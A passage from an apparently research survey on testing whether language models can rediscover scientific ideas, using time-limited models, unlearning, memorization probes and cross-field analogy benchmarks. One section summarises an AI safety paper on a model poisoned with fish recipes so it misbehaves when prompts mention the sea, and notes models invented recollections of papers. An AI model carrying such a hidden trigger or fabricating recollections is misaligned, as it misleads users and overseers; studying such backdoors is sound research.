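GPT-1900, by the developer Michael Hla, comes closest to a retrodiction test. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version was trained further on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal) and the spectrum of light from hot bodies. It had to reason about why the old theory failed. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The card gives no sample answers, so it doesn't show whether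 the model proposed that light comes in packets or only noticed that something was wrong. The extra training could also have leaked later physics into the model, because whoever chose the observations and rewards knew that physics.

Those observations lead towards quantum theory. For relativity, Hla trained a sister model of the same size on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. The model card, *GPT-1905*, published under the account name mhla, describes the model as having learned Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. The card reports no attempt to get the model to find special relativity.

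None of these models can take the interpretability test, because their training text covers neither neural networks nor digital computers. An experimenter could explain both in the prompt, and there is some evidence that such models can learn from examples. Given a few Python functions, talkie wrote a correct decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoder to a minus. But its training text doesn't cover sparse coding either, so talkie would have to invent the method, whereas the test measures whether a model can recognize that a known method fits the problem.

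### Models with a cutoff around 2020

A suitable model must have been trained on text about neural networks and sparse coding but not about their combination, which suggests a training cutoff at the end of 2020. Such models exist, mostly because financial economists need them. Testing whether anyone could have predicted a stock market crash requires a model whose training data doesn't describe it.

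In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues trained each ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT model only on text available by its cutoff date. They later added versions that can hold a conversation, in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Schwab and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of web text. They released a checkpoint for the end of every year from 2013 to 2024, so anyone can download the ones for 2020 and 2021.

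These models are weak. Kelly and colleagues report scores for the 2024 checkpoint, which was trained on more text than the 2020 one. It chose the sensible ending to a short description 72.2% of the time, close to the 76.0% of Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size with no date restriction. On harder grade-school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, it scored 35.1% and Gemma scored 54.9%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 31.3% on a test of simple, checkable instructions such as length limits. A model at this level is unlikely to produce a usable research proposal about polysemantic neurons, whatever text it was trained on.

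The training text is filtered web pages rather than a library of papers, so the model may know little about sparse coding. The conversational training also used recent examples. Kelly and colleagues removed their references to real-world events after the cutoff, but this filter might well miss later technical ideas.

The open Pythia models are another option. Their training data, the Pile, dates from the end of 2020 and includes scientific papers. But the largest model has only 12 billion parameters, and the models continue text rather than follow instructions.

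The yearly checkpoints may be more useful compared with one another than tested on their own. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. A modern model has usually also been trained on cleaner text and in a different way. Two checkpoints from the same series allow a fairer comparison. If the 2023 checkpoint proposed sparse coding for polysemantic neurons much more often than the 2020 one, but improved less on problems whose solutions had not appeared between the two cutoffs, most of the difference would probably be due to recall.

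### Removing a result by unlearning

Unlearning instead starts with a capable model and trains it further to lose one piece of knowledge. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed this as a test of discovery. To remove a theorem, the experimenter would also have to remove its paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it and the indirect chains of reasoning that lead to it, a set Yang calls the forget-closure. The model would then have to derive the theorem again from what remains.

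Yang reports no experiments, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a large one in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop disclosing them, one algorithm at a time. They then gave each model programming problems that needed the suppressed algorithm. They counted a program as a recovery if it passed all the tests within a time limit based on the original algorithm's speed.

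For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints in 128 attempts per algorithm. Results for the other 11 varied widely, with Gemma-4-12B succeeding in 88% of attempts for Dijkstra's algorithm and 3% for Prim's, a method for connecting points with the smallest total edge weight. The recovered algorithms tended to be simple. When Zhao and colleagues supplied step-by-step hints, both of the models that reason at length recovered every algorithm at least once, which shows that unlearning had not destroyed their ability to write the programs.

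The successes are harder to interpret, because unlearning may hide knowledge without removing it. Yang notes that a little further training or a suitable prompt can often bring it back. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. They also tried preventing the original models from writing words in an algorithm's name, which lowered recovery by 19–39%. They interpret this drop as a sign that the models relied on memory, which is probably right, though banning a familiar name might also interfere with reasoning that uses it as shorthand.

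Zhao and colleagues removed the method itself, but a test of whether a model can borrow sparse coding should remove only its use on neural networks. The boundary is hard to draw. Arora and colleagues' work on word senses leads almost directly to the answer, but it should stay because a researcher in 2020 could have read it. A model that has learned to avoid sparse autoencoders may also avoid sparse coding. The hint check would show whether it can still apply sparse coding when told to.

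### Checking whether the model remembers the paper

Whichever method they use, experimenters can also ask the model what it remembers. Liu and colleagues gave each of their five models the titles of ten target papers, without abstracts or a search tool, and asked what the papers contained. No model recognized a paper in any of the 50 queries. They concede that this test cannot detect whether a model remembers the method or a paraphrase. Because they tested only ten papers, the true recognition rate could still be as high as 26%, or about 70 of the 277 test papers.

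A title probe can also raise a false alarm. The title *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* almost states the paper's result, so a model could describe the paper well without having seen it. *Toy Models of Superposition* is a much less revealing title.

Asking for the authors avoids that problem, because nobody can deduce a name from a method. But a model may have picked up the names from reference lists without learning what the authors did, or learned the idea from a blog post that never named them. A correct answer about a detail, such as the number of features in an experiment, is the strongest evidence that the model knows the work. A wrong answer shows very little, since most researchers who know about sparse coding could not say how many basis functions Olshausen and Field used.

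All of these probes need a comparison with papers that were certainly in the model's training data, for the reason Luo and colleagues give. If the model can't identify who wrote those either, its failure to recognize the target doesn't show that the target was absent from training. The probes should also be run in a separate conversation from the test, so that they don't give the answer away.

With an open model, the experimenter can measure memory without asking anything. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both calculate how surprising a text is to the model, in bits per byte:

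$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\ln P(\text{text})}{\ln 2\times(\text{length in bytes})}.$$

Here $P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. For historical models, surprise at descriptions of events rises around the cutoff, while for the modern Llama-3.1-8B it stays roughly flat. Luo and colleagues caution that this check cannot rule out leakage. Low surprise is also ambiguous for research ideas. The abstract of a sparse-coding paper might be unsurprising because the model was trained on it or because the model can infer that the method suits the problem, and the test is meant to separate these two explanations.

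### Ignorant models are weak and strong models know the answer

Li and colleagues observe that the most capable models also have the latest training cutoffs. A test on sparse coding must therefore use either a small model trained without the later literature or a capable one trained on it. The test gives clear evidence only if the small model unexpectedly proposes sparse coding or the capable one unexpectedly fails to.

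The dilemma is partly financial. Kelly and colleagues argue that their models lag mainly because of scale, and their source, the FineWeb collection, holds 15 trillion tokens from 2013 to 2025. A much larger model with a 2020 cutoff therefore seems possible, although Zhao and colleagues call even retraining a model to exclude one algorithm prohibitively expensive. Less text is available for a 1930 cutoff. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

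More computing power would not solve everything, because much of a current model's skill comes from the training that follows pretraining, often with help from other current models. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during this stage, and after it, an earlier version of talkie answered in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building the answers in their training examples from the words of old documents, but their model is much weaker. To make a model with a 2020 knowledge cutoff reason like a 2026 model, developers would have to train it to reason without teaching it anything discovered after 2020.

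### Scoring models on what came after them

Li and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answers appeared after every model's training cutoff. For research ideas, this means testing a current model on cross-field borrowings published after its cutoff. The test can then use the most capable model available, and the model's training data cannot contain the answer.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) offers some evidence that a paper's publication date affects how well models do. In this test, a model works through the research behind a neuroscience paper by proposing questions and studies, receiving results and drawing conclusions. Cui divided 30 papers by whether they appeared before or after each model's cutoff. Four of the five models, all except DeepSeek-R1, did worse on the later papers.

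The comparison is rough because Cui shows the differences in a chart without numbers, and dividing 30 papers leaves small groups. Some of the cutoffs are also uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cui uses September 2025, the month of its release, which leaves little time for later papers to appear. The later papers may also have been harder, or have depended on recent background that the models lacked. A human comparison like the one Li and colleagues made would help settle that.

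A safer rule is to use only papers that appeared after the model's public release, since developers' stated training cutoffs can be vague. This would also help with the shortage of cases. Liu and colleagues collected 14,977 machine-learning papers with new methods from less than six months of 2026. If one in a hundred borrowed its method from another field, that would give about 150 cases, many more than the history of interpretability offers. However, it would be too early to judge the borrowed methods by whether researchers adopted them, so the answer key would have to be based on structural fit. Each new model would also need a new set of papers.

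It is hard to name a 2026 borrowing in interpretability that is ready to replace sparse coding as the target. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (October 2026), a weak candidate, studies how language models gradually forget their prompt. In physics, a no-hair theorem says that a settled black hole keeps almost no trace of what fell into it. The paper attributes the forgetting to the prompt's shrinking share of the model's attention as the text grows. In a small Pythia model, slightly increasing that share slowed the forgetting and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.6%. But a model could propose that remedy without the black hole analogy, and physics may have supplied little more than the name. An experimenter would need to establish which step, if any, the analogy made possible before using the paper as a target.

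## What models recover when later papers are hidden

In the experiments closest to a retrodiction test, researchers give a model the literature up to some date, collect its ideas, and look for those ideas in later papers. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) did this for ten AI topics, including alignment and safety, with a cutoff of June 2023. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 ideas, each with a problem and a method. For half, it started from a published paper, identified open problems, and retrieved other papers from before the cutoff while developing a method. For the other half, it received only the topic name.

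A program then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. It turned each idea and each abstract into a list of numbers and counted a match when the two lists were similar enough. Of the ideas made with retrieval, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the others. Jiang also gave each idea the score of the most successful paper it matched, weighting citations 60% and publication at a top conference 40%. The average score was 0.297 with retrieval and 0.119 without.

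A second language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas without seeing any later papers. Its overall ratings for the two sets of ideas were almost the same (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), but it rated those made without retrieval as more novel. Among the ideas made with retrieval, those it rated as more novel tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Among the ideas made without retrieval, the correlation was only −0.14, which could be due to chance.

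### Six months of future knowledge

Jiang's cutoff rule requires the model's knowledge to end *after* the cutoff, "with a safety margin", but a margin protects the test only if that knowledge ends before the first target paper appears. Llama-3.3's knowledge runs to December 2023, so its training data could include papers from the first six months of the period it had to predict.

The success the paper highlights falls in that gap. The model proposed a "multimodal adapter framework for controllable text-to-image diffusion", which matched IP-Adapter, an August 2023 paper with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter is a small add-on that lets an image generator take a picture as part of its prompt. The model may not have remembered the paper, since such a general idea could also have come from earlier work on adapters, but the example can't count as evidence of foresight.

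The comparison between the two halves is less affected, because the same model wrote both. The starting paper may still have prompted the model to reproduce later work on the same subject. Counting only matches with papers from 2024 onwards would remove most of the problem.

### What a match measures

The match rates depend heavily on the threshold. Nearly all similarities between AI texts fell between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched something. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two halves well, so the 81% is useful for comparing the halves but is a poor measure of how often the model anticipated real research.

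The impact score has a similar weakness. The median idea made with retrieval scored 0.403, and a conference paper scores 0.4 even if nobody cites it. A typical idea therefore got its score by resembling at least one paper at a top conference. These ideas matched nine papers each on average, and an idea in a busy area has more chances to match a successful one. This may also explain the negative correlation with novelty, since an idea unlike anything other researchers were doing would score low whether or not it was good. Ideas borrowed from distant fields often start out that way. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity.

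Vague ideas also have an advantage. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for five ideas at a time on 52 machine-learning topics, with twelve monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025, and checked each set against papers from roughly the next four months. When GPT-4.1 worked from a summary of recent papers, at least one of its five ideas matched in 76% of cases, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

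Qwen, the small model, probably wasn't the better forecaster. Another language model rated 832 of the ideas for generality, without seeing the later papers or knowing which model had produced each idea, and it rated Qwen's as much broader. Across the models in this check, the most specific ideas matched a later paper 20.5% of the time, and the most general 40.6%. Qwen kept most of its lead under a stricter matching rule, and the researchers say they cannot tell how much of the lead came from breadth. Still, a proposal to "decompose activations into interpretable parts" would match many later papers without naming a method, so a retrodiction test should not give it credit.

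### The same method in another field's words

Text similarity can also miss a correct proposal. Suppose a later paper proposes to "learn sparse features from language model activations". A model that reasons from neuroscience might suggest "fitting an overcomplete basis to population responses with few nonzero coefficients". The method is nearly the same, but the two phrases share no content words, so a similarity score based on word counts would be 0. "Learn principal components from language model activations" shares four of its six content words with the paper's phrase and would score 0.67, even though it proposes the wrong method.

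Jiang's program, SPECTER2, can recognize related terms, but it learned from citations, which teach it to place papers close together when one cites the other. Papers in two fields that have not yet exchanged a method seldom cite each other, so SPECTER2 may place a description in the source field's terms far from the paper that later makes the connection. Jiang warns that the program may miss methodological novelty expressed in different terminology.

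Sparse coding is a confusing case because both fields use the word "neuron". The shared word would raise the similarity, possibly by just as much for a proposal that gives the network's neurons the wrong role.

Adding a judge that reads the papers solves only part of the problem, because the judge cannot catch a relevant paper that the earlier selection missed. Li, Tang and colleagues showed the judge only the ten papers most similar to each idea, and Mao showed it only eight for each astronomy question. When a retrodiction test has an answer key, the judge can avoid this by comparing every proposal directly with the key.

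### Papers too new for any model to have read

Chen and colleagues asked models to recover a paper's idea from its earlier references. They reported separate results for 236 papers that became public after 22 March 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff they give for any of the seven models. On these papers, about 12% of the best single model's hypotheses matched the real idea, compared with 14% to 15% for all 643 papers. The system in which four models reviewed one another's hypotheses reached 31%, compared with 36% overall.

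The cutoff is partly an estimate, because Chen and colleagues inferred it from the release date of one model, Kimi K3. The newer papers also came from a different mix of fields, so the drop after the cutoff doesn't measure how much memory helped. For machine learning, the rates after the cutoff were often about the same as before it, or higher.

This is better evidence than Jiang's that models can recover ideas they have not read, though these models started with the right papers to read. Machine learning was also the hardest of the six fields. There, 9% of the best single model's hypotheses matched.

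### Hidden experiments in four safety papers

Another test was closer to interpretability, but its task was easier than proposing a new method. In August 2026, an experimenter removed everything except the main finding from four AI safety papers and asked seven models to predict the missing experiments. Each model made up to 64 proposals per run and had four runs at each budget. A judging model counted a proposal as correct only if it changed or controlled the same thing as the real experiment, whatever the predicted result.

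| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Found by at least one model | Best model's average with 64 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a description of intended values | 8 | 8 | 6.5 (GPT-5.4) |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their answers | 12 | 11 | 8.8 (GPT-5.5) |
| How pretraining affects alignment | 9 | 7 | 5.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Bad behaviour that appears only in some contexts | 7 | 2 | 2.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4) |

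The results varied more between papers than between models. More capable models did not clearly do better, and with 64 proposals, Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on every paper. But the ranges were wide, and four papers are too few to rank the models.

The last paper is the most relevant to borrowing. Its main finding was that a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes behaves well on standard questions but badly when a prompt mentions the sea. Five of the seven hidden claims connected this result to inoculation prompting, but no model suggested the connection. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction.

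The experimenter then revealed one of the five claims and asked three of the models for the rest. The models proposed that claim's closest extension in only about a quarter of the runs, and they never proposed two of the remaining claims in 35 runs. So failing to think of the technique doesn't fully explain why the models missed these claims.

The instructions may have contributed by asking for the controls and follow-ups that would complete the study, which encourages models to stay close to the original set-up. Many of the unmatched proposals were also sensible. One was to give the trained model to a tester who had not seen its training data and check whether the tester could find the trigger. Failing to predict a paper's experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model plans research badly.

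The experimenter first reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorized the pretraining paper, and left them out of the table's count for that paper. A reader pointed out that Haiku came out in October 2025, about two months before the paper, and that Sonnet's knowledge ended in May 2025. The experimenter then corrected the results, agreeing that the cutoff dates were wrong and that asking the models whether they recognized the paper was a poor check. These two models had probably invented their recollections.

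In a new check, each model tried to name a paper's authors from its title. No model could name any for the pretraining paper. For the paper on context-dependent behaviour, three models named four of the five authors, but those four had also written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject. The models also predicted the experiments in the context-dependent behaviour paper worst, which is hard to explain if they were remembering it. Both sides of the dispute came to think that memorization had not affected the results.

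### Finding the source and using it

Yang and Bing (2026), in *MOOSE-Star*, measure separately whether a model finds the source of an idea and whether it can build on it. They treat a hypothesis $h$ as the result of combining a research background $b$ with an inspiration $i$, usually an earlier paper. With a single inspiration, the probability of reaching the hypothesis is approximately

$$P(h\mid b)\approx P(i\mid b)\times P(h\mid b,i).$$

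The first factor is the chance of finding the inspiration, and the second is the chance of building the hypothesis from it. The two steps repeat for papers that combine several inspirations. *PreScience* (2026) similarly separates the task of selecting prior work from the task of generating the contribution.

Yang and Bing used papers from October 2025, mostly in biology, medicine and psychology. A language model split each one into a background, a hypothesis and the cited papers that inspired it. For 200 cases, a second model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained for the task, searched 3,035 candidate papers for the right inspiration.

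The search ranked the right paper in the top 50 in 28% of cases, compared with under 2% expected from random ordering. Extending the list to the top 100 raised the success rate only to 29%.

Building the hypothesis was easier for a strong model than finding the paper that inspired it. Yang and Bing gave GPT-5.4 the correct inspiration and scored its hypotheses out of 12, with 8 as the pass mark. It passed in 16% of all 200 cases, or 57% of those where the search had succeeded. The search missed the paper in 72% of all cases, and in the other 12% it found the paper but the hypothesis scored below 8.

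This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it uses a small model to search and a much stronger one to write. On the simpler task of choosing the right inspiration from 15 papers, the same small model scored 54%, about level with Gemini 3 Pro (55%) and GPT-5.4 (52%). But no one has ruled out that those larger models would do better with the full list.

Some of the wrong options in the simpler task were included because they shared keywords with the background or resembled the right answer. When all the wrong options were random papers instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 45% to 91%, so much of the difficulty lies in choosing between papers on related subjects. Cross-field borrowing can be difficult in a different way, because the wrong papers may share more vocabulary with the problem than the right one does. For example, a model might have to pick a paper on the visual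 cortex from a list where the other fourteen papers are about interpretability. This test doesn't measure whether a model can do that.

The full search has a similar limitation. It moves down a tree that groups papers by textual similarity, so a model with an interpretability problem would have to choose a branch leading to neuroscience near the top, before seeing the sparse-coding paper. In Yang and Bing's example of a success, the research question was about autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their components, and about keeping lysosomes, the compartments where this happens, intact after a spinal injury. The question already contained the key terms from the two inspirations, which were about lysosome damage in nervous-system injury (ranked 12th) and a protein that links autophagy to lysosomes (ranked 1st).

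He-Yueya and colleagues found that building the idea can be difficult too. Even when given both parent papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than a model with 4 billion parameters. After further training to produce insights similar to those in real papers, the small model beat Gemini 3 Pro by 34%. These findings are compatible with Yang and Bing's, because the models in He-Yueya's test received no research question and had to guess what problem the two papers might solve together, while Yang and Bing state the problem, as a retrodiction test would.

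If a model fails on sparse coding, the experimenter could apply this division by giving it Olshausen and Field's paper and repeating the question. If the model now proposes learning a dictionary from the network's activations, its first failure was in finding the source. If it still doesn't propose this, or confuses the network's neurons with the dictionary elements, it cannot yet carry out the transfer. The next section covers experiments that supply material from distant fields like this.

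### Searching the literature for contradictions

A program can also do part of the searching before the model proposes ideas. Mao compared three ways of generating astronomy questions from papers published through 2020, producing 125 questions with each. In the first, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed the most valuable open questions. In the second, a simple program without a language model found pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, such as when one reported a molecule and the other failed to detect it. GPT-4.1 then turned each disagreement into a question. The third method put the same disagreements into a fixed template.

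| Method | Questions that later papers answered | Questions whose premise they refuted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 15% | 0% |
| Search, then GPT-4.1 | 39% | 13% |
| Search, then a template | 25% | 2% |

GPT-4.1 alone barely beat the 11% answer rate of random questions about published results. The combined method also had the highest answer rate at cutoffs of 2010, 2015 and 2024. The 2024 cutoff tests GPT-4.1 on papers from after its training. The template was less consistent, beating GPT-4.1 alone only at the 2020 cutoff in this second experiment, which had about 50 questions per method and cutoff. Mao concludes that the useful signal lies mainly in the structure of the evidence, but the results are stronger evidence for combining search with a language model than for search alone.

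Part of the advantage comes from the form of the questions. A single paper can settle an either/or question about one planet, but only 5% of the questions from GPT-4.1 on its own named a specific object. Prompting for specific questions might have narrowed the gap, and Mao notes that the study tested only one way of prompting.

Interpretability researchers could use the same approach to find problems. For instance, a program could have flagged the disagreement between the two 2021 studies of integrated gradients on BERT, and a model could then have looked for the cause.

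The search program would be harder to build for interpretability, which has no equivalent of a catalogue of planets and molecules. Two papers may use "feature" for different things, or study networks that have no neurons in common. Finding a contradiction also leads to a question, but the test requires a method. The program pairs papers about the same object, so it would never pair a paper on image classifiers with one on the visual cortex. To find methods to borrow from other fields, it would need to index methods by the conditions they require, such as components that add together and are rarely active, and compare those with the conditions of the problem.

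Mao's evidence on memory does not apply to tests of whether a model can propose a specific method. Questions from GPT-4.1 alone had almost the same answer rate for periods covered by its training (14.7%) as for the period after it (16.0%), so training on the later papers gave no visible advantage. But those questions were so broad that a remembered result could hardly have improved them. In a test on polysemantic neurons, by contrast, remembering the words "sparse coding" would be enough to produce the right answer.

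## Experiments on taking methods from distant fields

A search for methods to borrow has to match papers by the structure of their problems, regardless of subject. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a large test of such searches from methods that researchers had already borrowed. Other experiments skip the search and either give a model material from a distant field or prompt it to draw an analogy. None of these experiments uses an interpretability problem, but they help separate three steps that a retrodiction test combines: finding a source field, recognizing that its method fits, and adapting the method.

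### What counts as a borrowing

Jung and colleagues accept a pair of papers if the papers share no topic in OpenAlex, their problems are analogous, and one paper's contribution helps to solve the other's problem when carried over through the analogy. OpenAlex is a catalogue that sorts research into about 4,500 topics.

The second condition has a formal definition. Let $q$ be the paper with the problem and $d$ the paper with the possible solution. Each has a set of objects and a set of relations among them, $R_q$ and $R_d$. A mapping $M$ pairs objects in $q$ with counterparts in $d$, and the shared relations are those that still hold after the swap:

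$$S=\{\,r(o_1,\dots,o_k)\in R_q : r(M(o_1),\dots,M(o_k))\in R_d\,\}.$$

The problems are analogous if $M$ pairs at least two objects and $S$ contains at least one relation. For example, an early paper on diffusion models converts a complicated data distribution into a simple one. A physics paper it cites drives a system from one equilibrium state to another. $M$ pairs the two distributions with the two states, and $S$ contains the relation "converts", which holds in both papers.

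A language model applied this definition, with a list of exclusions, to pairs made up of a paper and a work it cites. A borrowed name, a shared noun, a remark such as "both involve networks" or the unchanged use of a dataset did not count. The model labelled a pair an *observed* analogy if the citing paper used the contribution through the mapping, and a *potential* analogy if the texts supported a specific way the contribution could help but did not show that the paper had used it. This step discarded about 91% of the pairs. A second model then kept only the remaining pairs in which the citing paper had used the contribution.

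The correct answers are therefore borrowings that somebody made, as in a retrodiction test. But the wrong options exclude any paper that a model rated as useful for the problem, so a search does not lose points for finding an apt paper that nobody cited.

Two papers on different topics can still be fairly close. About 80% of the pairs span two of OpenAlex's 26 fields, but only 45% span two of its four broad domains, such as life sciences and physical sciences. In one pair, researchers who wanted gene sequences from cotton flowers drew on a paper that had obtained gene sequences from tilapia, a fish. Copying that method is sensible, but it takes much less insight than applying a method for studying the visual cortex to a language model.

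### Sparse coding as a worked example

The queries in this test state a goal and omit hints about the solution. A query about polysemantic neurons in the same style might be "How to identify the separate properties that a system represents when each of its units responds to several unrelated ones". The target is Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on overcomplete dictionaries. The right mapping pairs features with basis functions, the activation vector with the image patch, and the network's neurons with pixels.

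| Relation | In the network | In sparse coding | In principal component analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap on | Several features affect one neuron | Several basis functions affect one pixel | Holds |
| Add up to | Features add up to an activation vector | Basis functions add up to a patch | Holds |
| Outnumber | Features outnumber neurons | Basis functions outnumber pixels | Fails |
| Few present in | Few features are present in one activation vector | Few basis functions are present in one patch | Fails |

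The query includes only the first relation. Sparse coding meets the formal definition of an analogy with three paired objects and one shared relation, but so does principal component analysis. Only the last two relations distinguish sparse coding from principal component analysis, so a model that retrieves the right paper from this query has either supplied those relations or matched on something else.

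The shared word "neuron" can lead to pairing the network's neurons with cortical ones by mistake, and the first relation then fails. The word "image" can also mislead. When the network is an image classifier, the method should decompose its activation vector, because a dictionary learned from the photographs would describe the photographs, not the network.

A paper reporting that neurons in a brain region respond to several unrelated stimuli would share more words with the query than the sparse-coding paper does, and it would also share the first relation. But it would fail the condition of usefulness, because it would only describe the same difficulty in the brain. However, a query containing the word "polysemantic" might lead a search to Arora and colleagues' work on polysemy, which does contain the right method.

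### Searching for the source

The evaluation has 1,300 queries from 26 fields. For each query, a search ranks 151 papers. One is the real source, and the other 150 look relevant but do not help.

| Search method | Source among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7% |
| SPECTER2 | 9% |
| Matching words (BM25) | 16% |
| Best existing retrievers | 26% |
| Matching words after a language model expands the query | 44% |
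| Best retriever trained on earlier borrowings | 70% |
| A language model that reads the candidates | 81% |

SPECTER2, the program that Jiang used to match ideas with later papers, did only slightly better than random ordering. This supports the worry that SPECTER2 misses a method described in another field's terms.

The language model in the last row, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, read titles and abstracts in groups and chose the most promising. It ranked the right paper first for 58% of the queries, so recognizing a match seems much easier than finding it with an ordinary search tool. But some of this success could be recall, because the problems come from papers published between 2010 and 2025, and a 2026 model may have read that one paper drew on the other. The expanded queries raise the same doubt. In the version that performed best, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the query,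 and the search returns papers that resemble the passage. If the model has memorized the published solution, it can put that in the passage.

Recall is less likely to explain the trained retrievers' results. Jung and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter retriever without any problems or sources from one of the four broad domains, then tested it on that domain. Its success rate still rose by 38 to 54 percentage points, depending on the domain. The retriever had apparently learned something general about which papers contain methods that can be applied to problems in other fields.

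All of these rates assume a list that contains the answer. A researcher with a real library has no such guarantee.

### Relevant papers against random ones

A retrieved paper is useful only if the model draws on what it contains. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (Choi and Song, 2026) examined this with a library of 1,167 short summaries, each giving a problem and the method that addressed it. The summaries came from 446 papers in seven areas of machine learning, such as vision, speech and robotics. GPT-5 proposed a method for each of 30 problems under four conditions: with no summaries, with 21 from the problem's own area, with up to 21 from across the areas, and with 21 chosen at random. To find summaries from across the areas, a model first reworded the problem in the vocabulary of each of the other areas and searched with every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged which of two proposals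 was more novel.

| Cross-field summaries compared with | Wins | Losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 18 | 12 | 0.36 |
| Same-field summaries | 20 | 9 | 0.06 |
| Random summaries | 14 | 16 | 0.86 |

Choi and Song infer that models benefit from seeing varied material but do not reliably use the reason a particular paper was relevant. Their results are consistent with this, but 30 comparisons are too few to establish it. A condition needs 21 wins to be significant at the 5% level, and one with a true win rate of 60% would reach that threshold only about 18% of the time. The true win rate of cross-field over random summaries could be anywhere from 28% to 66%.

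The cross-field summaries were also poorly matched to the problems. They averaged 1.7 on a five-point scale where 2 means that a summary merely shares an area with the problem, and only 1.9 when the judge could see the reworded problem used to retrieve them. The experiment therefore compared random papers with papers that were mostly of little use too, so it provides little evidence of what GPT-5 would do with a paper that really fits, such as Olshausen and Field's.

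GPT-5 had to list what it had taken from each summary, and the one clear difference was in these lists. With random summaries, it credited at least one summary that played no part in its method on 8 of the 30 problems, compared with 1 for cross-field summaries (p = 0.016). So the content of the summaries had some effect on how GPT-5 used them, but not enough to affect the judged novelty.

Variety may also have made the proposals less coherent. Average coherence was 3.6 out of 5 without summaries and 3.3 with either cross-field or random summaries. In one proposal, on pretraining for sensor data, GPT-5 took a model of continuous time from robotics and a training objective from language research. The judge found the result more novel than the proposal written without summaries, but less coherent. GPT-5 never specified the separate source of noise that the borrowed objective needs.

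### Asking for an analogy first

Models may also find distant methods without a library if they first work out the structure of the problem. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) tested this on 50 biomedical problems. Each came from a paper that had solved it with an idea from another discipline. A model rewrote each problem to remove hints about that discipline.

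The researchers compared three prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first asked only for a solution. The second asked the model to name other fields and then look for solutions there. The third asked it to list the problem's objects and relations, map them to another field, and use the mapping to look for a solution. To measure variety, the researchers pooled 150 answers per problem and calculated the effective number of different answers, which counts near-duplicates as roughly one.

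| Prompt | Effective number of fields | Effective number of solutions | Solutions judged novel (Claude, GPT, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2%, 9%, 9% |
| Other fields | 2.8 | 8.3 | 22%, 27%, 38% |
| Analogy | About 5.7 | About 15.9 | 50%, 59%, 69% |

Telling the models to look in other fields hardly increased the number of fields they used. Asking for an explicit mapping doubled it.

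Four biomedical AI researchers compared analogy-based solutions with those from the second prompt. They judged the analogy-based ones more novel in 78% of their votes but reasonable in only 67%, compared with 86% for the others. They also agreed poorly on which analogy-based solutions were reasonable (0.16 on the scale where 0 is chance). A model rated the analogies as more distant than the ones behind the published solutions, which is not obviously an improvement, since the published solutions succeeded with closer analogies.

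The novelty score depends on whether anyone has already applied the method to the problem, and someone always has, in the paper the problem came from. A model that rediscovered the published borrowing would therefore lose points if the judge found that paper. The 266 papers that Shen, Druckmann and Zou collected would make good material for a retrodiction test, but these scores measure nearly the opposite of success at retrodiction.

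They also picked one promising idea for each of four problems and had a coding agent implement it. One problem was to predict how individual cells respond to a drug, where existing models tend to learn only the average response. The language model compared cells with consumers who react differently to the same economic policy, and proposed finite mixture models, which describe a population as a blend of subgroups. Combining this method with an existing predictor cut the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13 and barely changed the accuracy of the average. Used alone, the mixture model predicted the spread fairly well (0.42) but did badly on the direction of the average effect, so someone, or the agent, had to work out the useful combination.

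Another analogy was between short strands of genetic material and a chessboard, because a motif's effect depends on its position, as a chess piece's value does. Features based on chess programs' tables of piece values improved a simple linear model on 11 of 12 tests. These gains are real, but the ideas were hand-picked, and nobody implemented the other prompts' suggestions for comparison. Mixture models are also standard in machine learning, so a language model could easily propose them without drawing on economics.

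### Restating the problem without jargon

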